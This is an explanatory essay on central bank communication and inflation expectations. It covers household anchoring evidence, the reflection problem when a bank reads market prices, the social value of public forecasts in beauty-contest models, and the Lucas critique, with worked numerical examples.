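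The experiment is also biased in the other direction, because the control group has lived for years in a country whose central bank talks about inflation constantly, and some of its members already know the target. The experiment therefore measures only what one more message adds, not how much of the public's present belief the bank has produced through decades of speeches and, above all, by keeping inflation low. Measuring the bank's total influence would require a comparison group that had never lived under its policy.

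An experiment is therefore good at showing which messages people understand and believe after reading them, but it is a poor measure of how much the public's expectations already reflect what the bank has said.

### Are household expectations anchored?

If most people don't know the inflation target and forget it within months of reading it, their expectations probably aren't anchored to it. In *Inflation, Expectations and Monetary Policy*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2025) conclude that the expectations of households and firms mostly aren't anchored, and weren't before or during the inflation surge either. By their criteria, people with anchored expectations would make forecasts close to the target, disagree little, revise their forecasts only slightly and be confident in them, and their long-run forecasts wouldn't move with their short-run ones. They find that households and firms meet none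 of these criteria.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko explain this with what they call a cycle of selective inattention. People ignore inflation and the central bank when inflation is low, and start paying attention when it is high, which is when they learn that the bank is missing its target. More Americans knew the target after the surge in inflation than before it, but the two economists don't count this as a success.

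Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair, called expectations anchored when they are "relatively insensitive to incoming data". In one test based on this definition, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated how closely long-run forecasts follow short-run ones. If expectations are anchored, the coefficient should be zero. In recent data it was 0.65 for firms, 0.6 for households in the Michigan survey and 0.4 for professional forecasters.

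That is far from zero, but the test may not measure quite what Bernanke meant. Some people answer every question about inflation with high numbers because they are pessimistic or bad with percentages. They would produce a high coefficient even if no news ever changed their minds. A stricter test would be to follow the same people over time and check whether their long-run forecasts move when their short-run ones do.

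A common objection is that households are the wrong people to study, because investors set long-term borrowing costs, firms set prices, and employers and unions set wages, while most households just pay what the shop charges. Coibion and Gorodnichenko agree that firms' expectations matter most directly in standard models, but they find that firms' expectations are at least as poorly anchored as households'. They add that even financial markets fail a strict test of anchoring, since a surprise interest-rate rise of 0.1 percentage points lowers the inflation that investors expect five to ten years ahead by about 0.04 percentage points. Households are also hard to separate from wage setters, because they include the workers who ask for raises or look for better-paid jobs.

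To show that households' expectations matter, Coibion and Gorodnichenko use the Phillips curve, an equation that relates inflation to expected inflation, how far unemployment is from its normal level, and shocks such as a jump in energy prices. When they include both households' and professionals' one-year forecasts, the coefficient is about 1.3 for households and about 0.3 for professionals. Short-run forecasts also fit better than long-run ones.

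A good fit doesn't show that household expectations cause inflation, which was Rudd's complaint about this literature. In theory, the coefficient on expectations should be about 1, but with household forecasts alone it is 1.5. Households would produce a coefficient above 1 if they noticed inflation as it arrived and adjusted their forecasts only partly. The choice of horizon is also in dispute. Gertler's (2025) discussion of the paper turns to a version of the curve built on trend inflation, the rate people expect in the very long run. If that version is right, a household's forecast for next year matters less than whether it thinks inflation will eventually settle down.

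Others reply that informed households are better anchored, citing the BIS survey, but that survey asked only about the next twelve months. It shows that informed people expected lower inflation in 2025, not that their long-run expectations would hold steady in a shock. The kind of information also matters, because when inflation is high, knowing the target lowers a household's forecast while knowing the latest inflation news raises it. In January 2023, the euro area households that paid the most attention to inflation gave forecasts closest to its recent rate of 8.6%, and therefore far from the 2% target.

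There is strong evidence that households don't know the Fed's inflation target and expect more inflation than the Fed wants, but much weaker evidence on whether this did any damage. By September 2024, US inflation was close to the target again, while the household surveys that Coibion and Gorodnichenko trust most still showed high expectations. If those expectations drove inflation as strongly as their estimates suggest, it should have been harder to bring down. They argue that inflation fell because the supply problems behind the surge went away, which they call "bad luck followed by good luck", and that central banks had little to do with it. Hajdini, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Inflation Since the Pandemic*, attribute more of the surge to demand, including demand that low interest rates encouraged.

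Coibion and Gorodnichenko advise central banks to communicate most while inflation is low, when people believe simple messages but rarely come across them. The effect of one message fades within six months, so the bank would have to keep repeating it. The closest thing to a test of repetition is a quarterly survey in Italy that, for about a decade, told some firms the latest inflation rate each time and told others nothing. According to Weber and colleagues, the scaled effect averaged −0.45 while inflation was low, so the message kept working quarter after quarter, but the effect shrank to −0.04 once inflation passed 5%. These firms were already answering a survey, whereas a central bank that wants the same result from households must first get them to read the message.

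## Using a signal that already reflects your own policy

When a central bank uses other people's inflation forecasts to set interest rates, it is partly responding to its own plans. Bond traders and professional forecasters, unlike most households, follow what the bank says. They know it will respond to high inflation, and their forecasts allow for the response. When they expect 2%, the economy may be calm, or they may have spotted a problem and trust the bank to deal with it. If the bank concludes from the 2% that it doesn't need to act, it will be wrong in the second case.

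### The monkey and the mirror

Alan Greenspan, as chair of the Fed, used to say that he had to act in accord with the bond market. At a Boston Fed conference, the economist Paul Samuelson (1994), in *Panel Discussion*, compared him to "a monkey who for the first time has seen a mirror". The monkey sees its reflection react and thinks it is learning something new. In Samuelson's view, the signal Greenspan took from the market reflected what he himself had said earlier.

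Samuelson's example was the weekly release of M1, a measure of the money supply. If M1 had grown faster than expected, traders sold bonds. He said they didn't believe that money growth drives inflation, but they thought the Fed believed it and would raise interest rates. The Fed would have been wrong to treat the sell-off as independent evidence of coming inflation, though it could have learned something about its own reputation.

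This is an anecdote from someone who knew the traders, and Samuelson probably exaggerated when he said they mostly had no independent judgement about inflation. Central banks can't ignore markets, either. *What Policymakers Can Learn from Asset Prices* (Bernanke, 2004) points out that asset prices are both the main channel through which monetary policy reaches the economy and a source of timely information about it.

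### What goes wrong when a bank targets forecasts

Bernanke and Woodford showed in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997) that a central bank usually can't set policy by adjusting its interest rate until private forecasters expect 2% inflation, even if their forecasts contain useful information. Strictly targeting private forecasts typically leaves no rational-expectations equilibrium, meaning no situation in which people's forecasts are right on average given the policy that those forecasts lead to.

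Their model is dynamic, with prices that adjust slowly, but a one-variable example shows the logic. Let u be the number of points by which inflation would exceed 2% if the bank did nothing. Forecasters know u and the bank doesn't. The bank tightens by k points for every point that the forecast is above 2%, and each point of tightening takes a point off inflation. Forecasters allow for this, so

forecast − 2 = u − k × (forecast − 2), which gives forecast − 2 = u / (1 + k).

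The forecast moves less when the bank reacts more strongly. If u is 3 and k is 1, the forecast is 3.5% and the bank tightens by 1.5 points. If k is 9, the forecast is 2.3% and the bank tightens by 2.7 points.

Strict targeting means offsetting every deviation completely. Forecasts would then always be 2% and would contain no information about u. The bank would see no deviation and wouldn't tighten, so inflation would be 5% and the forecast would be wrong. A forecast of 5% would also be wrong, because the bank would respond to it, so no forecast is consistent with the policy it causes.

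A bank might see a forecast of 2.3%, work out that u is 3, and tighten by the full 3 points. But it would then be tightening by ten times the deviation instead of nine. Once forecasters learned to expect this, their forecast would fall to 2.27%.

Coming close to strict targeting also makes policy very sensitive to measurement error. With k at 99, a forecast of 2.03% leads to almost the right amount of tightening, but only if the bank measures the forecast perfectly. A survey error of 0.1 points would make it tighten by 9.9 points too much or too little.

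Looser forecast-based rules can have the opposite problem, where too many forecasts would turn out right. Suppose that in another simple economy, this year's gap between inflation and the target equals the gap people expect next year minus the bank's tightening, and the bank tightens by three times next year's expected gap. Inflation could stay on target forever, but the gap could also be 4 points this year, −2 the next, then 1, then −0.5. In the first year people expect −2, so the bank eases by 6 points, and −2 + 6 = 4. In the second year they expect 1, so the bank tightens by 3, and 1 − 3 = −2. Every forecast comes true, although nothing else in the economy caused these gaps, and a path that started at 8 would work just as well. Economists call this indeterminacy, and Bernanke and Woodford found that forecast-based rules are particularly prone to it.

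They concluded that a central bank has to rely on its own structural model, a set of equations for how interest rates, spending and prices affect one another. But according to Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, they suggested that a bank could put private estimates of inflation shocks and potential output into its model. In the first example above, the bank would ask forecasters about u instead of inflation. The forecasters would answer 3 whatever the bank planned to do, and the bank could tighten by 3.

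Woolsey, an economist, objects that neither the bank nor any forecaster has the true model. Forecasters who disagree about how the economy works will also disagree about what counts as a shock. He doubts that indeterminacy would arise among real forecasters. He thinks the bank should combine its own forecast with private ones and adjust a little even when it believes the private ones are wrong. This advice is reasonable but leaves open how much weight the outside forecasts should get.

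### How much weight to give the market

Morris and Shin (2018), in *Central Bank Forward Guidance and the Signal Value of Market Prices*, work out an answer in a small model of this circularity, the reflection problem. Let θ (theta) be the policy setting that would suit the economy. Nobody observes it directly, but there are three signals of it:

- Each trader i has a private signal, x(i), with precision β.
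- All traders see a public signal, y, with precision α. Morris and Shin describe it as conventional wisdom or a fashionable market story.
- The bank has a signal of its own, z, with precision γ, such as a survey it hasn't published yet.

Precision is one divided by the variance of a signal's error, so a higher number means a better signal. The bank wants its action r to be as close as possible to θ, and it follows the rule

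r = λa + (1 − λ)z,

where a is the average action of traders, which the bank reads from market prices, and λ is the weight it gives the market. Traders want to match both the bank's action, with weight w, and the state of the economy, with weight 1 − w. A trader's best reply is therefore w times her best guess of r plus 1 − w times her best guess of θ. After substituting the bank's rule for r, this becomes

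a(i) = wλ × (her guess of a) + (1 − wλ) × (her guess of θ).

The more the bank listens to the market, the more each trader has to guess what other traders will do. For that purpose the public story is more useful than her private information, because everyone else has heard it too. In equilibrium she puts weight ξ (xi) on her private signal and 1 − ξ on the public one, with

ξ = β(1 − wλ) / (α + β(1 − wλ)).

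When the bank averages over all traders, their private errors cancel out, leaving a = ξθ + (1 − ξ)y. So ξ measures how much the market reveals about the economy, as opposed to repeating the common story. The bank's expected squared error is

λ²(1 − ξ)²/α + (1 − λ)²/γ.

The first part is the error in the public story, which reaches the bank through market prices, and the second is the error in the bank's own survey. Morris and Shin's numerical example sets w, α and γ to 1 and β to 2, which gives these results:

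| Bank's weight on the market (λ) | Informativeness of the market (ξ) | Bank's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

A central bank that relies entirely on the market does no better than one that ignores it. When the bank gives the market a weight of 1, it copies the traders, who copy the public story, so nobody's private information has any effect. The best weight is 0.63.

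The row for 0.90 shows how a bank could get this wrong. If it studied the market during a period when it gave prices no weight, it would find them quite informative, with ξ at 0.67. If ξ stayed there, the best weight would be 0.90 and the expected error only 0.10. But once the bank adopted that weight, ξ would drop to 0.17 and the error would be 0.57. This is an instance of the Lucas critique, the argument that relationships estimated under one policy can change under another. In this example, forecasting regressions can't show how useful an indicator is, which is the question posed in the subtitle of *Nonstandard Indicators for Monetary Policy* (Woodford, 1994).

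The figure of 0.63 also assumes that the bank can commit to its rule before traders act. Once traders have acted in the belief that λ will be 0.63, ξ is fixed at 0.42. The market is then informative enough that the bank would do best to raise the weight to 0.75, which would cut its error from 0.27 to 0.25. Traders who expect this will rely more on the public story from the start. Without commitment, the weight settles at 0.71, the market is less informative, and the bank's error is 0.29, compared with 0.27 under commitment.

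That loss is small compared with the loss from going to either extreme. The numbers also come from a severe case, because with w at 1 traders care only about guessing what the bank will do. If they cared equally about the economy, ξ would fall only from 0.67 to 0.50 even if the bank relied entirely on the market.

A more important assumption is that the bank can't adjust for the public story. If the bank knew y exactly, it could subtract the story's effect from the market reading. For example, if ξ is 0.5, the market reading is 3 and the public story is 4, then θ must be 2, because half of 2 plus half of 4 is 3. Morris and Shin show that this could reduce the bank's error almost to zero, but they don't consider it realistic, because market stories change faster than policy. Central bankers read the same news as traders, so they can probably correct for some of the story's effect. Correcting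 for it precisely would be hard, because any mistake about the story is magnified when ξ is low.

### Evidence from financial markets

In an inflation swap, one side makes fixed payments and receives payments that depend on actual inflation. A pension fund that has promised inflation-linked pensions might buy one for protection. The fixed rate is a common measure of the inflation markets expect. Shin (2017), in *Can central banks talk too much?*, noted that swap rates had begun to move in lockstep with the yields on ordinary bonds, and Morris and Shin say this was particularly so after 2014.

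Bond yields and swap rates normally move together to some extent, because ordinary bond yields include compensation for expected inflation. The reflection problem could explain why they came to move so closely together. If traders know that the central bank eases policy when swap rates fall, they buy bonds as soon as the rates fall, which pushes yields down too. The bank's announcement that it watches swap rates may be enough to cause this, even if the bank doesn't act.

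Morris and Shin also mention a rival explanation. When bond yields fell, investors who wanted steady fixed payments may have turned to the fixed side of inflation swaps as a substitute for bonds. Bond yields and swap rates would then move together even if nobody was trying to guess the bank's next move. Morris and Shin leave the question open, and the common movement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. On either one, the swap rate is a poorer guide to expected inflation than it looks. But giving swap rates less weight in policy would make them more informative only if the reflection problem is the cause.

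We have better data on how central banks' statements affect markets. Forward guidance is a statement about the likely future path of interest rates. Central banks used it heavily when rates were already near their floor. Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019), in *Can more public information raise uncertainty?*, compared several forms of it in seven countries between 2000 and 2016, using only periods when the policy rate was at or below 1%. For each of 4,919 releases of economic data, they calculated how far the figure differed from market expectations and how much the yield on two-year government bonds moved from an hour before the release to an hour after it. The table shows the movement for a one-standard-deviation surprise, in hundredths of a percentage point.

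| Guidance in force | Example | Movement in yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.44 |
| Open-ended | Rates will stay low "for an extended period of time" (ECB, 2013) | 0.49 |
| Tied to economic conditions | Rates will stay low at least while unemployment is above 6.5% (Fed, 2012) | 0.10 |
| Tied to a date over 1.5 years away | Rates will stay low at least through mid-2013 (Fed, 2011) | 0.13 |
| Tied to a date up to 1.5 years away | Rates will stay put until mid-2010 (Bank of Canada, 2009) | 0.94 |

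Open-ended guidance made no clear difference. Guidance tied to economic conditions or to a distant date reduced the reaction by more than two-thirds, as one would expect if traders believed rates wouldn't change whatever the news. Forecasters also disagreed less about future interest rates under these two kinds of guidance.

Surprisingly, guidance tied to a near date doubled the reaction to news. *How to signal the future path of interest rates?* (2019), a plain-language summary of work by Ehrmann and colleagues, explains this with two opposing effects. Guidance gives traders more information about future rates, which directly lowers their uncertainty. But it also makes them rely less on their private information, so prices reflect less of that information and everyone learns less from them. When guidance is weak, the second effect can be larger, leaving traders more uncertain than before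 and more sensitive to news.

The doubling is the least secure of these results. Campbell (2019), commenting on the paper, advised caution about this result but found the theory worth attention. The effect disappeared in later data from periods when central banks were also buying bonds on a large scale. Most observations of long-dated guidance come from the United States, so the difference between near and distant dates may partly reflect differences between countries. Another possible, simpler explanation is that a promise covering the next nine months draws traders' attention to the tenth, and they then watch the data for hints about what will happen that month.

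The study measures what happens when the bank talks, not how much weight the bank gives the market, so it doesn't test Morris and Shin's formula. But its well-supported results show that bond yields barely move on bad news when guidance is strong. If a bank giving such guidance watches yields to learn about the economy, a quiet market is weak evidence that the economy is fine.

### Keeping a usable signal

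The bank can protect itself most directly by capping the weight it gives to signals that its own messages strongly affect. It doesn't need to find the exact optimal weight. In Morris and Shin's example, any weight between 0.50 and 0.75 gives an error of at most 0.31. The error rises steeply as the weight approaches 1, so the damage comes from relying mainly on the market to decide what to do next.

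Committing to the cap in advance is harder, because nobody outside the bank can see how much weight a committee gave to bond prices. As a partial substitute, the bank could publish its own forecast and explain where it differs from private ones, which is close to what Bernanke and Woodford proposed. In *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, Woodford describes central banks that already set policy by their own projections and discuss these in public, including those of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand. If such a bank started to copy the market, outsiders might notice. Samuelson would have been sceptical of any fixed rule, since he had watched one after another fail and preferred good sense.

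The bank can also invest in sources that its messages influence less. In the model, making its own survey four times as precise, for instance by asking four times as many people, cuts the best weight to put on the market from 0.63 to 0.44 and the expected error from 0.27 to 0.12. It also raises ξ from 0.42 to 0.53, because traders know that the bank depends on them less and so have less reason to guess one another's views and more reason to use what they privately know.

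Households that have never heard of the inflation target are useful to a central bank because their mistakes about inflation are less likely to come from the bank's own statements. The same is true of first-time survey respondents, and of firms answering questions about their own orders and costs, which they can report without guessing the next interest-rate decision. These sources are slower than markets, and households can still be badly wrong about inflation for reasons unrelated to the bank.

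In the model, the survey has this value only while traders haven't seen it. If the bank published the results before deciding, they would become another public signal for traders to copy. Morris and Shin find that more precise public information can leave the bank better or worse informed.

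## Deciding how much to say when everyone listens to one voice

When a central bank publishes a forecast, everyone gets the same extra evidence. Someone deciding alone could only gain from it, because she could give a poor forecast little weight. But many people who follow central banks also care what others will do, and a forecast that everyone has read is a good clue to that. They may rely on it more than its accuracy justifies, and if it is wrong, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

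### Being right and agreeing with others

Morris and Shin studied this problem in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), using a model economists call a beauty contest. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared investors to newspaper readers trying to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

Consider a forecaster who wants to predict inflation correctly but doesn't want to stand out from her rivals. Let θ be next year's inflation. She has a private signal x with precision β, perhaps from talking to firms, and everyone sees the central bank's forecast y, which has precision α. She gives weight w to matching other forecasters and 1 − w to being right, so her best forecast is

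(1 − w) × (her guess of θ) + w × (her guess of the average forecast).

If w were zero, she would weight each signal by its share of the total precision. The bank's forecast would get α / (α + β), which is the weight its accuracy justifies.

Now suppose that every other forecaster puts weight k on her own private signal and 1 − k on the bank's forecast. Private errors cancel out over many forecasters, so the average forecast is kθ + (1 − k)y. Our forecaster's best forecast becomes

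(1 − w + wk) × (her guess of θ) + w(1 − k) × y.

Her private signal affects only her guess of θ, where it has a weight of β / (α + β). Its total weight is therefore (1 − w + wk) × β / (α + β). In equilibrium she behaves like everyone else, so this must equal k, and solving for k gives

weight on the bank's forecast = 1 − k = α / (α + β(1 − w)).

This is larger than α / (α + β) whenever she cares at all about matching others.

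For example, suppose her own evidence points to 6%, the bank says 2%, and the two are equally precise. Her best guess is 4%. She expects her rivals' private evidence to point to 4% on average, but they have also read the bank's 2%, so she expects their average guess to be 3%. By the same logic, she expects them to think that the average guess is 2.5%, and each further round of guessing about guesses gets closer to 2%. If w is 0.75, she ends up forecasting 2.8%. She gives the bank's forecast a weight of 0.8 when its precision justifies only 0.5, even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning.

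### When a better forecast does harm

In this model, matching others has no value to society, because a forecaster who predicts the consensus better than her rivals gains only what they lose. Society cares about how close forecasts are to θ, and the expected squared error of a forecast is

(α + β(1 − w)²) / (α + β(1 − w))².

More precise private signals always reduce this error. A more precise public signal reduces it only if α is greater than (2w − 1)(1 − w)β. With w at 0.75 and β at 1, that threshold is 0.125, and the formulas give these results:

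| Precision of public signal (α) | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Spread of forecasts (variance) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | less than 0.01 | 0.22 |

If the bank raises its forecast's precision from 0.05 to 0.125, forecasters' expected error rises from 1.25 to 1.33. If it raises the precision from 0.5 to 1, the error falls from 1.00 to 0.68. Publishing the forecast is better than saying nothing only once its precision reaches 0.5. If people gave the forecast only the weight its precision justifies, every improvement would help, and the error at 0.125 would be 0.89.

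Morris and Shin add that forecasters who rely less on their private evidence also have less reason to gather it. The model holds β fixed, so it leaves out this loss.

### How likely is harm?

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model actually supports openness. The factor (2w − 1)(1 − w) has a maximum of one eighth, at w = 0.75, so more precision can do harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as a private one. If w is 0.625 or 0.875, the public signal has to be less than a tenth as precise. If w is 0.5 or below, more precision never does harm.

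Central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any private forecaster does. Svensson also cites research by Christina and David Romer which found that the Fed's forecasts were more accurate than commercial ones. He therefore considers it conservative to assume that the bank's forecast is only as precise as private ones. If they are equally precise, publishing is always better than silence, because the bank's forecast only has to be more precise than (2w − 1)β, which is less than β.

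Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply, also called *Social Value of Public Information*. They noted that when people care mostly about matching, a forecast must be quite precise to be worth publishing. At a w of 0.95, for example, the bank's forecast has to be at least 90% as precise as a private signal.

Their more important point is that in the original model, everyone's errors are independent. In their counterexample, two forecasters care equally about being right and about agreeing, and both have been misled by the same mistaken story. Half of the error in each private signal comes from that story and half is the forecaster's own. The bank has two sources. In the version used here, one contains the full error from the story, and the other is free of it but has a random error of the same size.

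If the bank publishes only the clean source, the forecasters' expected squared error is 0.35. If it combines both sources into its best estimate, the variance of its error halves, but the forecasters' expected squared error rises to 0.39. The published figure includes an error already in their forecasts, so it is less useful for correcting them.

Svensson responded that the bank's first source should contain the story at only half strength, as it would if the bank collected private signals and averaged them. Publishing the combined estimate then lowers the error to 0.20. By the same formulas, publishing breaks even when the source contains the story at about 80% strength. Publishing therefore does harm only if the bank's source is more exposed to the mistaken story than the forecasters are. That could be true of a bank that relies on bond prices, but it probably isn't true of one that surveys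 firms about their own orders.

### When agreement has value

Forecasters gain nothing as a group by agreeing, but firms that invest in related technologies may all do better if they invest together. *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2006) describes an earlier model of such investment by George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro Pavan, in which more precise public information always raises welfare. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) is more general, and shows that a motive to match others makes people more sensitive to public information and the whole economy more volatile. Whether that is bad depends on whether people coordinate more than is best for them as a group.

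Baeriswyl and Cornand (2012), in *Reducing overreaction to central banks' disclosures*, cover both situations with one formula. They define society's loss as the spread of people's actions around the average plus λ times the squared error of the average itself. Morris and Shin's model is the case where λ is 1. Silence is better than publishing if

α / β < λ − 2(1 − w).

With w at 0.75, the right-hand side is 0.5 when λ is 1, as in the table. If λ is 0.5, the right-hand side is zero, so the bank should always publish. If λ is 2, it is 1.5, so publishing is worse than staying silent even when the public signal is somewhat more precise than private ones.

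Svensson's assumption of equal precision is therefore reassuring only if shared mistakes aren't much worse than scattered ones. Shared mistakes may well be worse for total spending in an economy, because nothing offsets them, whereas when mistakes are scattered, people who spend too much offset those who spend too little.

### How people behave in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people can follow a long chain of guesses about guesses. *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) tested this with 288 participants, mostly students, who played the game in pairs. Each player saw a private and a public signal of a hidden number, and the two signals were equally accurate. When players were paid only for accuracy, they weighted the signals equally, as they should. When they were also paid for matching their partner, they gave the public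 signal more weight, but less than the theory predicts. Even when they were paid only for matching, they kept using their private signals, which prevented them from coordinating fully.

They behaved much like someone who assumes that others give each signal the weight it deserves, responds to that, and reasons no further. Cornand and Heinemann show that more precise public information always helps people who reason this way. In the table's worst case, with α at 0.125, such people would give the public signal a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.33, and their expected error would be 0.94, slightly lower than with no public signal.

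However, this assumes that people judge the precision of a signal correctly. Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014), in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, tested this with 108 people in groups of six. The private signal was always within 10 of the hidden number, while the public signal was within 5, 10 or 20, depending on the round. Participants first guessed the number and then chose an action. For 72 of them, the action was rewarded 85% for closeness to the others and 15% for closeness to the number. They gave the public signal these weights:

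| Largest error in public signal | Weight it deserves | Weight in guesses | Predicted weight in actions | Observed weight in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The middle row shows a public signal crowding out private judgement. The public and private signals were equally good, but the weight on the private signal fell from 0.50 to 0.25 once matching was rewarded.

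The last row is more worrying for a publisher because people gave a poor public signal far too much weight even when they were only guessing the number. The wish to match others made this worse. If everyone gave the signal a weight of 0.61, the expected squared error would be about 55, compared with 33 for people who ignored it.

These results probably overstate how badly people judge precision. The deserved weights in the table come from a calculation that changes with each pair of signals. Someone who used one fixed weight per row would do best with 0.80, 0.50 and 0.20, which are closer to the weights people used. Participants also had to choose a point between their two signals, and many picked the middle, which pulls the averages towards 0.5.

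How much people want to match each other may not be fixed either. In *Public information and the concern for coordination*, Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira let people choose how much to care about matching. They found that a public signal pulls people towards coordinating unless their private information is very precise.

### Does agreement mean better forecasts?

If private forecasts move closer together after a central bank starts publishing its own, the bank may have informed the forecasters or replaced their judgement. The spread of the forecasts alone can't show which happened. In the first table, a public signal with a precision of 0.125 cuts the spread from 1.00 to 0.44 but makes forecasts worse, while one with a precision of 1 cuts it to 0.04 and makes them better.

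A publication can also help every individual forecaster while hurting someone who uses the average of their forecasts. If the bank's publication has a precision of 1, each forecaster's expected squared error falls from 1.00 to 0.68, but that of the average forecast rises from zero to 0.64. This is because private errors cancel out in the average, while the bank's error doesn't, since every forecaster now shares it. Real forecasters already share some errors, so their average is never perfect, but a publication can still make it worse.

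The clearest field evidence of narrowing comes from a study of forward guidance by Ehrmann and colleagues, who found that forecasters disagreed less about future interest rates when guidance was strong. They probably agreed more mostly because they had better information, since the bank sets the rate and knows its own intentions. That explanation doesn't extend to inflation or share prices, which the bank doesn't control directly. If the Fed's inflation forecasts are more accurate than commercial ones, forecasters who move towards them should become more accurate on average, but that doesn't show how much private evidence they stop using.

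Other field studies suggest that public information can do harm. Cornand and Heinemann describe a study by Michael Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher of how markets responded to statements by members of the Fed's rate-setting committee. Ehrmann and Fratzscher argued that imprecise public information made the committee's next decisions harder to predict. Andrew Hertzberg and colleagues studied firms that borrow from several lenders, and found that making information about these firms public increased defaults on average and permanently reduced the firms' debt. This fits the idea that lenders react to what other lenders have just learned as well as to the news itself. But researchers can't see what each lender or trader privately knew, so neither study directly measures how much private judgement was lost.

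### Precision and timing

Statistical offices face this problem with early estimates, which are timely but often need revising. Morris and Shin report that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures made markets too volatile. They also mention that some people blamed flawed British earnings data for unjustifiably tight credit in 1998.

Waiting also has a downside, because people still have to make decisions in the meantime and may all rely on a worse figure. A reasonable rule would be to publish an early estimate if the size of past revisions suggests it is at least about as precise as what its users already know, and otherwise to delay it.

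### Telling only some people

Cornand and Heinemann propose that a central bank should always publish the most precise information it has, but sometimes only to part of the public. Those who hear it can use it, and they have less reason to overweight it because they know others haven't heard it. The best share of the public to inform is (α + β) / (3wβ), or everyone if that is more than 1.

With w at 0.75 and α at 0.125, the bank should tell half the public. The average expected error is then 0.96, compared with 1.33 if it tells everyone and 1.00 if it tells no one. When the two signals are equally precise, the bank should leave out one person in nine. But this lowers the average error only to 0.67, from 0.68 if it tells everyone, and the people left out have an error of 1.00.

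The experiment by Baeriswyl and Cornand raises a further doubt. They had 126 participants play in groups of seven, with w at 0.85. When everyone saw a public signal as precise as the private ones, its average weight was 0.68. When only five of the seven saw it, the average across the group fell to 0.48, as intended. But the five who saw it still gave it a weight of 0.67, so nearly all of the fall came from the two who didn't see it.

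Central banks could limit their audience by briefing only a few journalists or leaving speeches unpublished. Cornand and Heinemann think that people who get the information will often keep it to themselves, because they would lose their advantage by sharing it. That advantage also makes the proposal unfair, and Baeriswyl and Cornand doubt that a central bank could defend it politically. A statistical office that did this would violate its duty to serve the public impartially. Most households already hear little of what a central bank says, so its audience is limited even when it doesn't deliberately exclude anyone.

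### Stating uncertainty and publishing dissent

Baeriswyl and Cornand prefer ambiguous statements, which everyone hears but each person understands slightly differently. In their experiment, ambiguity lowered the average weight from 0.68 to 0.50. But an ambiguous statement tells people less, and it is hard to hold officials to it afterwards.

A published range of uncertainty is different, because everyone sees the same range. It can't remove the motive to match others, since the people in Morris and Shin's model overweight the public signal even though they know exactly how precise it is. But a range can help people who would otherwise think a forecast more reliable than it is. The evidence is mixed. In the household experiment by Eva and colleagues, a wide range made people less likely to change their forecasts, but participants in the laboratory gave a poor signal too much weight despite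 knowing how large its errors could be.

A central bank can also publish its committee members' separate views, including dissenting ones. In the basic model this has the same effect as publishing a single, more precise forecast, because everyone would combine the views in the same way. It can help when some of the views contain a mistake that forecasters share. In the example with the mistaken story, forecasters' expected error was 0.39 when the bank merged its two sources into one estimate. The same method gives 0.36 if the bank publishes them separately, because each forecaster can compare the contaminated source with her own evidence and correct for part of the shared mistake. Publishing only the clean source would be slightly better, but the bank would have to know which one that was.

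## Checking whether past relationships survive a change of policy

A central bank's forecasts depend on relationships in past data, such as how closely people's inflation expectations follow recent inflation. Those data come from years when the bank followed a particular policy and people had got used to it. If the bank changes its policy, people may change their behaviour too, and an equation that fitted the old data well can badly mispredict the new policy's effects. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

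Suppose a central bank has an inflation target of zero but has been lax for decades, so that 80% of any inflation is still there a year later. People have noticed, so they expect 0.8 times last year's inflation. The bank then adopts a strict policy under which only 20% persists. Once people understand the change, they expect 0.2 times last year's inflation. After a year of 5% inflation, an equation estimated under the old policy predicts that people will expect 4%, but they actually expect 1%.

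The mistake leads the bank to set interest rates too high. If it wants a real rate of 2% and believes that people expect 4% inflation, it sets its nominal rate at 6%. But people expect only 1%, so the real rate is 5%, and the bank restrains spending far more than it meant to.

Another thirty years of data from the lax period would only have confirmed the figure of 0.8. Lucas's objection was that the relationship itself changes with the policy, so even someone who knew the old relationship exactly would be wrong to assume it held under the new policy.

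### How beliefs get into the equation

Lucas's main example was the Phillips curve. The large forecasting models of his day implied that a government could permanently have less unemployment if it accepted more inflation. In his own model, firms see the price of what they sell but not the general price level. A baker who sees the price of bread rise can't tell whether people want more bread or all prices are rising, and only the former is a reason to bake more. In simplified notation,

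output above normal = h × b × (inflation − expected inflation), with h = R / (R + G).

Here b measures how much more firms produce when their own price is relatively high. It depends on tastes and technology, so it should stay the same when policy changes. R is the variance of relative prices, such as the price of bread relative to shoes, and G is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. The ratio h is the share of a price rise that firms attribute to their own market, and it depends on policy through G.

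If b is 2 and both variances are 1, h is 0.5 and the slope, h × b, is 1. If an erratic policy raises G to 9, h falls to 0.1 and the slope to 0.2, although nobody's tastes have changed. An economist who estimates the slope from past data gets only the product of h and b, and can't tell how much of it reflects preferences and how much reflects beliefs.

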